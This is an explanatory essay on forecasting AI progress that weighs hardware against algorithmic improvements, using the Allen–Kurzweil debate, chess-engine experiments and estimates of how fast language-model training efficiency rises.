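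AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument in steps. The software could come from understanding the brain, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measurements. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, 34 years might be enough. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen called the advances in existing AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle." That was a fair criticism in 2011, but it was not an estimate of how fast AI would improve.

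A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen didn't seem to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil said he had written the book partly to answer critics who thought software was "stuck in the mud" while hardware improved exponentially.

In one argument, he compared technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can precisely predict the pressure and temperature of the whole gas. Similarly, he thought individual projects were unpredictable but overall progress was smooth. When engineers reached the limits of vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew and computing kept improving.

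A gas is predictable because it has an enormous number of molecules and no single one matters much. The comparison works if progress in AI is likewise the sum of thousands of small improvements. If human-level AI instead depends on five insights of the kind McCarthy joked about, there are too few to average out. Kurzweil's best data also measured the price and capacity of hardware, while Allen and Greaves were asking about software.

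Kurzweil also used the size of the genome to dispute Allen and Greaves's claim that every structure in the brain is unique. He said that specifying 100 trillion connections separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that the design of the brain takes up only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. He concluded that the brain must consist of a limited number of patterns repeated many times.

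This is a good reason to think that the design of a learning brain is fairly short, although living cells do a lot of work in carrying it out. But we can infer little from this about how long people will take to find an equivalent. There are 2 to the power of 400 million possible programs of 50 million bytes, and even ideas that fit on a single page, such as Boole's logic, can be hard to find.

The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which quotes both sides at length, mostly agrees with Allen. It warns that simulating networks of neurons and then vastly expanding them would be a "dead end trap" that wasted billions of dollars. Companies have since spent far more than that on expanding networks of very simplified neurons, and these are now the most capable AI systems.

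The first big success came a year after the exchange, when a neural network called AlexNet won a photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. Its successors learned to translate, write and program with little help from brain science. That is strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's premise that such software requires a prior understanding of cognition. It also counts against Kurzweil's expectation that discoveries about the brain's modules would guide AI.

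### A better algorithm that needs little compute

In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that language models will not lead to superhuman AI. He thinks a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the human brain learns, eventually will, but nobody has found it yet. He expects this algorithm to be fairly simple and to need surprisingly little compute.

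His main evidence is people, who invented language, science and industry without existing text to learn from. Some learning algorithm can therefore do this. People also learn from much less data. A child typically hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, at least 150,000 times as many. Evolution gave children a head start, but the genome is too small to hold much detailed knowledge, and it can't contain facts about algebra or aeroplanes.

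The brain estimates suggest how little compute might be enough for human-level AI. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years (about a billion seconds), a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. The 1,250 H100 chips that could hold one byte per synapse could do that many operations in about nine days at their peak rate.

If Byrnes is right, AI companies passed the necessary amount of hardware years ago, and extrapolating their spending does very little to predict when human-level AI will arrive. But the calculation assumes an algorithm as efficient as the brain, and nobody has such an algorithm. A team looking for one might need thousands of trial runs. If Carlsmith's figure is 1,000 times too low, which he thought possible, a single run would take 10²⁷ operations.

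Several leading researchers have also said that larger versions of existing systems won't be enough, without agreeing on what is missing:

| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI |
| March 2025 | Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | Scaling up language models will not reach human-level AI |
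| September 2025 | Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson* | Language models are a poor starting point because they do not learn from their own experience |
| November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | The "age of scaling" is giving way to another age of research, with much bigger computers |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs |

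Language models have improved very quickly since then, including in mathematics. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply during 2026, which makes it harder to believe that language models were close to a ceiling in 2025.

It doesn't refute Sutskever or Hassabis, who both expected new ideas to arrive. The meaning of "current approaches" also keeps changing, because laboratories change their methods with almost every model. Scaling the methods of March 2025 might well have failed, but that failure would hardly have delayed anyone if the missing ideas turned up within a year.

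### Could old computers have run modern methods?

One way to test the strong form of the algorithm-centred view is to work out how long newer methods would have taken to run on older machines.

AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Processing one picture takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times as many because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the network. The developers trained the network on 1.2 million pictures about 90 times each, for a total of about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

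The usual estimate for training GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, is 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, so this estimate corresponds to about 170 billion tokens, or roughly 17 passes through the training text. OpenAI didn't publish the number of passes, so the estimate could be several times too high or too low.

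The fastest supercomputer of 1998, ASCI Red, did about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP/s on the TOP500 test. Dividing the training compute by that speed gives:

AlexNet: 5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 385,000 seconds, or 4.5 days

GPT-2: 1.5 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.3 × 10¹² ≈ 1.15 billion seconds, or 37 years

The best computer of 1998 could have trained AlexNet in less than a week, 14 years before AlexNet appeared. Training GPT-2 on the same machine, starting that year, would have taken until about 2035.

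These times are optimistic, because training a network would probably have run more slowly than the TOP500 test. At a tenth of the speed, AlexNet would have taken 45 days to train. The machine had roughly 600 gigabytes of memory, but it was split into pieces of about 128 megabytes, so even AlexNet's 240 megabytes of adjustable numbers would not have fitted in one piece. Programmers would have had to spread the network over several processors and keep them synchronised.

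The pictures were a bigger obstacle. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection that researchers built about a decade later by downloading photographs from the web and paying people online to label them. Text was easier to find. Google's 1998 prototype had already stored 24 million web pages, about 148 gigabytes including formatting code, while GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

One run would not have been enough either. AlexNet's developers used two graphics cards sold for video games, which they could run for a week whenever they had a new idea. A hundred such attempts would have occupied ASCI Red, a nuclear weapons computer, for more than a year.

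McCarthy's claim was about much slower machines. The table ignores memory and counts each instruction as one operation.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet | Time to train GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory computer, 1970s | 10⁶ | 16,000 years | 48 million years |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1976, at its peak rate | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 99 years | 300,000 years |
| AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 5 × 10⁸ | 32 years | 95,000 years |
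| ASCI Red, 1998 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 4.5 days | 37 years |

Running a trained network takes far less computation than training it. At a million operations a second, AlexNet would take about 23 minutes to label a picture, if the computer could read the network from disk in pieces. McCarthy was therefore right that a slow machine could do impressive things with the right program, but researchers had no practical way to get this program except by training it.

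McCarthy could still be right, because he was talking about the best possible methods and the table covers only two that people have found. Later networks matched AlexNet with much less training compute, and nobody knows how far such savings can go. But the table does show that knowing about neural networks would not have been enough for researchers in the 1970s to build modern AI.

Researchers may already have known AlexNet's main ideas by 1998. They had been training networks with backpropagation since the 1980s, and in 1998 LeCun and colleagues published a convolutional network that read handwritten digits. AlexNet added some useful techniques, but it was mostly a much larger network of the same kind, trained on much more data. In this case, a lack of hardware and data seems to have held the field back more than a lack of ideas.

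### Ideas that replace compute and ideas that use it

With unlimited compute, AI would require almost no ideas. The simplest chess program would play perfectly, and a search through every possible program would eventually find an intelligent one. Byrnes accepts that simulating the whole of animal evolution would work in principle, but thinks people will find the right algorithm long before they have enough compute to try. Ideas and compute can therefore replace each other, and forecasts depend on how much compute a typical idea replaces.

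Some ideas save more computation than any hardware could provide. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's error to find how a small change in each adjustable number would affect that error. It does this for all the numbers at once, using about as much computation as running the network two more times. The obvious alternative is to change one number, run the network again and see whether the error falls. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, so each round of adjustments would take 1.5 billion runs, and training would take about 500 million times as much computation. There are cleverer alternatives, but nobody has trained a large language model from scratch with one.

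The transformer is harder to classify. Google researchers introduced this network design in 2017, and almost all language models use it. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time, so most of a large chip sat idle during training. A transformer can work on all the words of a training passage at once. Researchers could have made this discovery earlier, but much of its value came from making fuller use of existing chips, so it would have been of little use in 1976.

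Reinforcement learning on language models can also be taken as evidence for either view. The developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, lets it try each one many times, and adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed that this could greatly improve performance in mathematics and programming, and that the model did better still when it had longer to think. Someone with McCarthy's view can point out that years of larger pretraining runs had not produced the same gains. Someone with Moravec's view can answer that the method works by using more compute in both training and inference, and that it needs an already capable model, because a model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from.

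## Hardware against software in chess and other long-studied problems

It is hard to tell how much an invention like the transformer depended on faster chips, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. The effects of hardware and software can be tested more directly on some older problems. For example, chess programs from the 1990s still exist, so anyone can run one on a modern computer, or limit a modern program to 1990s computing power.

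### Six fields in 2013

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from fields where progress is easy to measure. One was satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Engineers use it to check chip designs. Another was integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of lorries to send, must be whole numbers.

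| Field | Progress | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 2007–2011 | Practical problems that came up in successive contests took 35% less time after two years | Very small, since the contests used similar machines |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, on very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one rank a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear, since computing power grew 10,000-fold |
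| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Integer programming | Some programs doubled in speed every year | None, since the tests used fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Smaller and smaller gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

She concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. If hardware had doubled a program's speed ten times, better algorithms would have doubled it another five to ten times.

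The 50 to 100% estimate is rough, and Grace called her paper "a collection of first glances". The physics examples came from a report arguing for more investment in simulation, and impressive cases would have helped that argument. Integer programming had attracted attention because it improved so quickly. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence".

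Later tests broadly support the view that algorithms matter about as much as hardware. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran satisfiability programs dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and programs dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, with 15 minutes per problem. The two pairings solved a similar number of problems, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

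Integer programming improved even faster. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that leading programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a gain of more than 500,000 times. A single new version brought almost a tenfold speedup. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) attributes that jump mainly to "cutting planes", extra constraints that rule out fractional answers. Ralph Gomory had published a method for generating them in 1958, but it took about four decades to get the idea to work well in practice.

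### Why the size of the problem matters

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from one kind of problem, closely related to integer programming. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson checked the claim against 113 problems that textbooks treat as important, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. They traced the improvements through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers.

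Algorithms for around half of the problems had improved little or not at all. For 14% of the problems, they had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because the first algorithm took exponentially longer as the problem grew and a later one did not. For the rest, the rate of improvement depended heavily on the size of the problem.

Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps to process n items and a new one takes n log n steps, where log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

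| Items (n) | Old algorithm (n²) | New algorithm (n log n) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million steps | About 10,000 steps | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion steps | About 20 million steps | 50,000 times |

A computer 1,000 times as fast gives the same speedup at either size. That speedup is ten times the new algorithm's with 1,000 items, but only one-fiftieth of it with a million.

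Sherry and Thompson found this pattern across their whole collection. Algorithms improved faster than hardware for 18% of problems with a thousand items, 30% with a million and 43% with a billion. Algorithms for the median problem improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at those sizes, and improved faster than hardware only at about a trillion items.

They counted worst-case steps and ignored constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 50n steps counts the same as one that takes n. This could exaggerate progress if newer algorithms tend to have larger constants. They could reconstruct the full number of steps for about 65% of the problems, and for those, including the constants made almost no difference.

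Sherry and Thompson suggest that algorithms have been especially important in fields with huge datasets, such as machine learning. That seems plausible, but they studied only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and neural networks don't. In *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when an approximate answer is good enough. Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 places took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 places in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems they surveyed had benefited much from approximation.

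Algorithmic progress on a problem can also end. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that about half of such problems already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly as possible. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for general intelligence.

### Separating the two in chess

Chess has a long record and a consistent measure of strength, the Elo rating. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a series of games. Grandmasters need a rating of 2,500, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

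Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. For 104 Go programs, it accounted for 49%.

The 88% attributed to hardware may include gains from software, because chess algorithms were improving over the same decades and this method attributes any simultaneous gains to computing power. In the same data, computing power grew by 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven years. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, or about 270 in that time. Two steady trends would therefore give a figure close to 242 even if much of the improvement came from software.

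Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers have shown the effect of computing power directly. Weather forecasters, for example, test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a bigger computer. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they can't show that it accounts for 88% of the progress in chess.

Gains from hardware and software can also be hard to separate in rating lists. Grace found that the top rating on a Swedish list jumped at the end of 2008, when the list moved to faster computers and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. In *Hardware vs Software*, a forum thread from that year, one contributor thought outsiders underestimated software. The contributor granted that software's lead over hardware might be mostly due to Rybka, but thought ten years was long enough to smooth out such jumps.

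### Old programs on new machines, and the reverse

Separating the effects of hardware and software requires changing one while keeping the other fixed. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. He limited the number of positions it could examine, to imitate slower computers, and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs.

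Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating at 68 MIPS, about the speed of an ordinary 1994 PC. Moravec had rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess, about 44,000 times as much, although the two MIPS figures come from different methods. Hippke repeated the analysis in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), counting positions per second instead of converting to MIPS, and found that the matching PC was from about 1997. PCs running the software of their time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of progress.

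The rerun also shows that returns to computing power diminish quickly. With 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3,302. Halving the number of positions lowered its rating by only 14 points, while halving it from about 8,500 to 4,300 lowered the rating by 335 points.

Running an old program on new hardware was harder. Hippke wanted to use Fritz, a top program of the 1990s, but its early versions couldn't connect to modern testing software. Rebel 6, another strong program of that period, could connect, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern version of Stockfish. Those losses show that Rebel 6 was weaker, but not by how much.

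Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version. Over those eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast, enough to close 30 to 50% of the gap in ratings. Software accounted for the other 50 to 70%. The range is wide because matches between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference in strength.

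Hippke later ran the match against Rebel on a rented server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put its rating at about 2,690. Its rating on a 1994 Pentium had been 2,415, so roughly 200 times the computing power added about 275 points.

### Two fair comparisons that disagree

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment, and Hippke ran the 2021 tests in response. Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Hippke's figures allow a rough estimate of all three.

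| | 90,000 positions per move | 17.5 million positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | About 2,690 |
| Stockfish 8 | About 2,870 | About 3,300 |

More computing power alone adds about 275 points to Rebel's rating. Replacing Rebel with Stockfish on the slow machine adds about 455. Doing both adds about 885, which is 155 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 155 points exist only because Stockfish makes better use of a fast machine, and there is no correct way to divide them between hardware and software, even with perfect data. Hardware accounts for 31% of the improvement if they are credited to software, and 49% if they are credited to hardware. The exact shares mean little because the ratings come from different lists.

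Hardware progress looks much more important if we measure how much money each kind of progress saves. Christiano used Hippke's graphs to estimate how much a team would have had to spend on computing to win the 1995 world computer chess championship, which Fritz won. With Stockfish 8 and 1995 hardware, the team could have spent about 50 times less than the winner, and with 1995 software and modern hardware, well over 1,000 times less.

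But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, software looks much more important, because the old programs could hardly reach that level with any amount of hardware. They already gained little from more computing power.

The 1995 target suits the question of how much sooner an existing ability could have arrived. Human-level AI is more like 2015-level chess was in 1995, since nobody has a program that reaches it on computers they can afford. A forecaster in 1995 who extrapolated hardware and assumed the programs would stay the same would have been far too pessimistic about chess.

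Even the comparison on old hardware overstates the contribution of software, because developers now set the values in a program's scoring formula by playing enormous numbers of test games, more than they could have run in 1995. Christiano wanted to leave out any knowledge that took this much computing to acquire, or at least measure its effect. Doing so is even harder for neural networks. A commenter on his proposal noted that the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core with almost no search, but only after training that would have been impractical on the hardware of 20 years earlier.

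Some software ideas also became useful only with later hardware. Regan describes a way of storing a chess position as a set of 64-bit numbers, with one bit for each square. Programmers had discussed it since the late 1950s, but it became clearly better than the alternatives only when processors could handle 64 bits at once.

### From chess to general ability

Christiano thought chess was worth studying because its record of progress is unusually long and clear, though he did not consider it the most relevant field for future AI. He argued that machine learning also advances through "a slow accumulation of little tricks", so the returns to research in chess are some evidence about the returns in machine learning. The evidence is stronger when several fields show the same pattern, and in chess, Go and satisfiability neither hardware nor software explains nearly all of the progress.

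Another commenter objected that chess has a long, smooth record because progress was slow, and that a problem one breakthrough solved overnight would never produce such a record. Some problems have improved almost entirely through hardware and others through a single paper, so a forecaster needs a reason to think AI resembles chess. Christiano replied that he knew of very few cases where a huge breakthrough came after people already cared about the problem.

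The fixed goal is a bigger difference, in my view of the evidence a decisive one for anyone hoping to borrow an exact ratio.

 

Stockfish is thousands of Elo points stronger than the first chess programs, but it can still only play chess. General ability grows partly by adding new tasks, which a speedup on an old task cannot measure. Grace also warned that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate progress on the things people care about.

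Machine learning is the field in her survey closest to today's AI, and its past progress predicted its later progress poorly. She cites the speech researcher Roger Moore, who thought in 2012 that programs transcribing conversations were approaching a limit, with 20 to 50% of words wrong. The field then switched to large neural networks, and by 2017 systems from Microsoft and IBM got only 5 to 6% of words wrong on a standard test of recorded telephone calls.

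## Measuring algorithmic progress in neural networks

The speech systems of 2017 ran on faster chips, learned from more recordings and used better training methods than those of 2012, so researchers can't tell from their error rates how much each change helped. To isolate the effect of better methods, they estimate how much training compute a new method saves.

Measuring algorithmic progress in neural networks is harder than rerunning an old chess program on a faster computer. Researchers must retrain a network for each amount of compute they want to test, which can cost millions of dollars for a large one. Most estimates therefore rely on models that companies trained for other purposes.

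### Effective compute

Researchers usually express the savings as effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. The factor is the compute that older methods need for some result, divided by the compute that newer methods need for the same result. If a certain test score took 10²⁴ operations to reach with the methods of 2022 and 10²³ with those of 2024, the efficiency factor is 10. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2024 then has 5 × 10²⁵ operations of effective compute, so it should be about as good as a model trained with that many operations and the methods of 2022.

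Nobody trained that larger 2022 model, so researchers have to estimate how well it would have performed. One way is to train several small models with the old methods and extrapolate from their results. A cheaper way is to pick a performance level that some model has already reached and track how much training compute later models need to reach it.

The efficiency factor is a residual that covers everything the count of operations leaves out. If a company removes junk from its training text, the factor rises even though the algorithm is the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text generated by other models, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

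Errors in compute estimates also end up in the residual. Most companies keep their training compute secret, so outsiders estimate it, and if their figure for an old model is twice the true value, the apparent efficiency gain doubles. Differences between companies can also inflate the apparent gain. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI had probably been more efficient than xAI all along. Treating the difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a 244-million-fold gain per year, which is far faster than the real rate.

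Measured algorithmic progress leaves out some real improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep their chips busy as the chips get faster and more numerous. If a company's chips run at the same percentage of their peak rate as last year, this work adds nothing to its measured algorithmic progress, even though the company could not have trained its larger model without it. Similarly, FlashAttention makes transformers faster by moving less data in and out of memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of floating-point operations.

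### From AlexNet to language models

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made a well-known early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, their 2020 paper for OpenAI. They retrained image-recognition networks developed after AlexNet and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. The compute required therefore fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, halving every 15 or 16 months.

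These savings change the answer to whether old computers could have run modern methods. Ignoring memory limits and the lack of training images, the AI researcher's computer of 1998 would have needed 32 years to train AlexNet, but could have reached the same accuracy in about nine months with the best methods of 2019.

The estimate covers one task and one level of accuracy. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results in 2022 and found faster progress, with compute requirements halving every nine months. They attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30 to 55% to compute and 10 to 30% to data. The ranges are wide because all three improved together.

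*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied a similar method to text. Its researchers collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted passages from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its size and the amount of text it learned from:

loss = A ÷ (effective size)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

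Effective size is the model's actual size multiplied by a factor that grows by a constant percentage each year, and effective data is defined the same way. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted well on models they had left out when fitting it. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The common figure of threefold progress a year comes from this estimate.

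Compute still contributed more than algorithms. Over roughly a decade, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 by this estimate, while the compute developers used grew about 10-million-fold. If every tenfold gain counts equally, compute accounts for about 60% of the total gain. Its share also rose over time. Besiroglu, who also co-led this study, told MIT's computer science laboratory that algorithms had probably kept improving at a steady rate and only looked less important because developers had scaled up compute so much.

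The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Anson Ho, another of the paper's lead researchers, has called the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". A calculation on updated data gave a much wider confidence interval, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

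### Sixfold a year on a broad set of tests

Loss on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether a model can write a program or solve a physics problem. Tests of those abilities tend to last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which is too short to measure a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 38 tests into one scale.

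Researchers gave each of 179 models a capability number and each test a difficulty number. A model should score 50% on a test when its capability equals the test's difficulty, more when its capability is higher, and less when it is lower. The researchers used a computer to find the numbers that best fit 1,324 actual scores. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Two models can be compared this way even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

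The next step was to separate compute from everything else:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k, the researchers looked at Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation in several sizes in nearly the same way. They got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a year's improvement in methods and data helped about as much as using six times the compute.

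The weak point is k, which rests on only 12 models in three families. The original Llama family gives a saving of about five times a year, Llama 2 four times, and Llama 3.1 twenty times. The confidence intervals run from almost no progress to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, they found progress of about ninefold a year. The two groups differ because a company can build the most capable model by spending more on compute, without having the best methods.

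### Sixteenfold to sixtyfold for catching up

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls. He measured performance with an index that averages ten tests. For each of several scores on the index, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them.

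The lines had very different slopes, with one implying a twofold saving a year and another a 30,000-fold saving. Their median was 16-fold. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

A commenter objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were largely responsible for the result. If a company uses a huge amount of compute to make up for poor methods, the next company to match its model will look very efficient. Scher removed both models and got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold. The commenter then withdrew that claim, but noted that a drop from 57 to 44 was still a large change from removing one or two data points.

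The general worry is reasonable, because a single model can shift a trend line substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 with a similar score and, by outside estimates, far less training compute, but nobody had discovered a huge improvement in that week. Later models may also have been trained more on the kinds of questions in the index. And Scher used reasoning models' scores from when they had the most time to think, so some of the reduction in training compute came from using more inference compute.

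Small differences in these rates compound into large ones within a few years. The last column below applies each rate for three years, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

| Estimate | What had to stay the same | Saving per year | Compute to match GPT-4 three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on standard texts | 3 times | 7 × 10²³ |
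| Ho and colleagues | Capability on 38 combined tests | 6 times | 9 × 10²² |
| Scher, median | Score on an index of ten tests | 16 times | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Scher, weighted average | Score on an index of ten tests | 60 times | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last figure is very hard to believe because it is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-2. It also doesn't match what Scher measured for models like GPT-4, since the line for the score band that GPT-4 opened fell by 8.6 times a year until July 2025. The sixtyfold average depends heavily on higher scores, where the lines were steeper and covered a year or less.

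### Catching up and moving ahead

Matching an existing model should take fewer resources than building the first one, even if nobody discovers anything new. A company that comes second knows that the goal is possible, and may know roughly how the first company did it. It can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In 2019 researchers at Hugging Face used distillation to make DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train.

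That 3% leaves out the compute that went into BERT. Leaving it out is fine when estimating how soon a smaller company could match today's best system, because that system already exists, but misleading when estimating when the best systems will get better, because a company with the most capable model has no better model to imitate.

Alibaba's Qwen models show how quickly a smaller model can catch up with a larger one. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is close to Scher's sixtyfold rate. But Alibaba trained the smaller model partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, so the comparison doesn't show that Alibaba could have improved its largest model at the same rate.

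Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a study of loss would have found almost no progress between them. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that overall progress had recently been about 4.5-fold a year, while progress on loss alone had probably slowed to less than threefold a year as companies concentrated on other things.

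The relevant rate for forecasting when human-level AI will first exist is that of the most capable models, which is probably closer to Ho and colleagues' sixfold than to Scher's sixtyfold. A catch-up rate is more useful for estimating how soon many companies could have it. Epoch AI's best guess for overall progress is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though it warns that this "might change depending on the day".

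### Innovations that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements that would explain a severalfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given result. They built a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

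The team tested changes such as newer ways of representing each word's position in a sentence and newer rules for adjusting the network's numbers during training. Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all of them together, the modern network needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the standard design for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements must have overlapped.

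Gundlach and colleagues added generous estimates for better data and other innovations they hadn't tested, which brought the total gain to about 76-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. They suspected that most of the missing gains appear only in larger models, so they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes to check.

Both designs followed a scaling law, but the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. Given these exponents, that multiple nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

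The other innovation of this kind concerns how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers developing a model called Chinchilla found that it was better to increase both equally, to about 3.2 times their previous size. The two methods give similar results for small models, but the difference grows with scale.

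Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for 2023.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer, still using Kaplan's recipe | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

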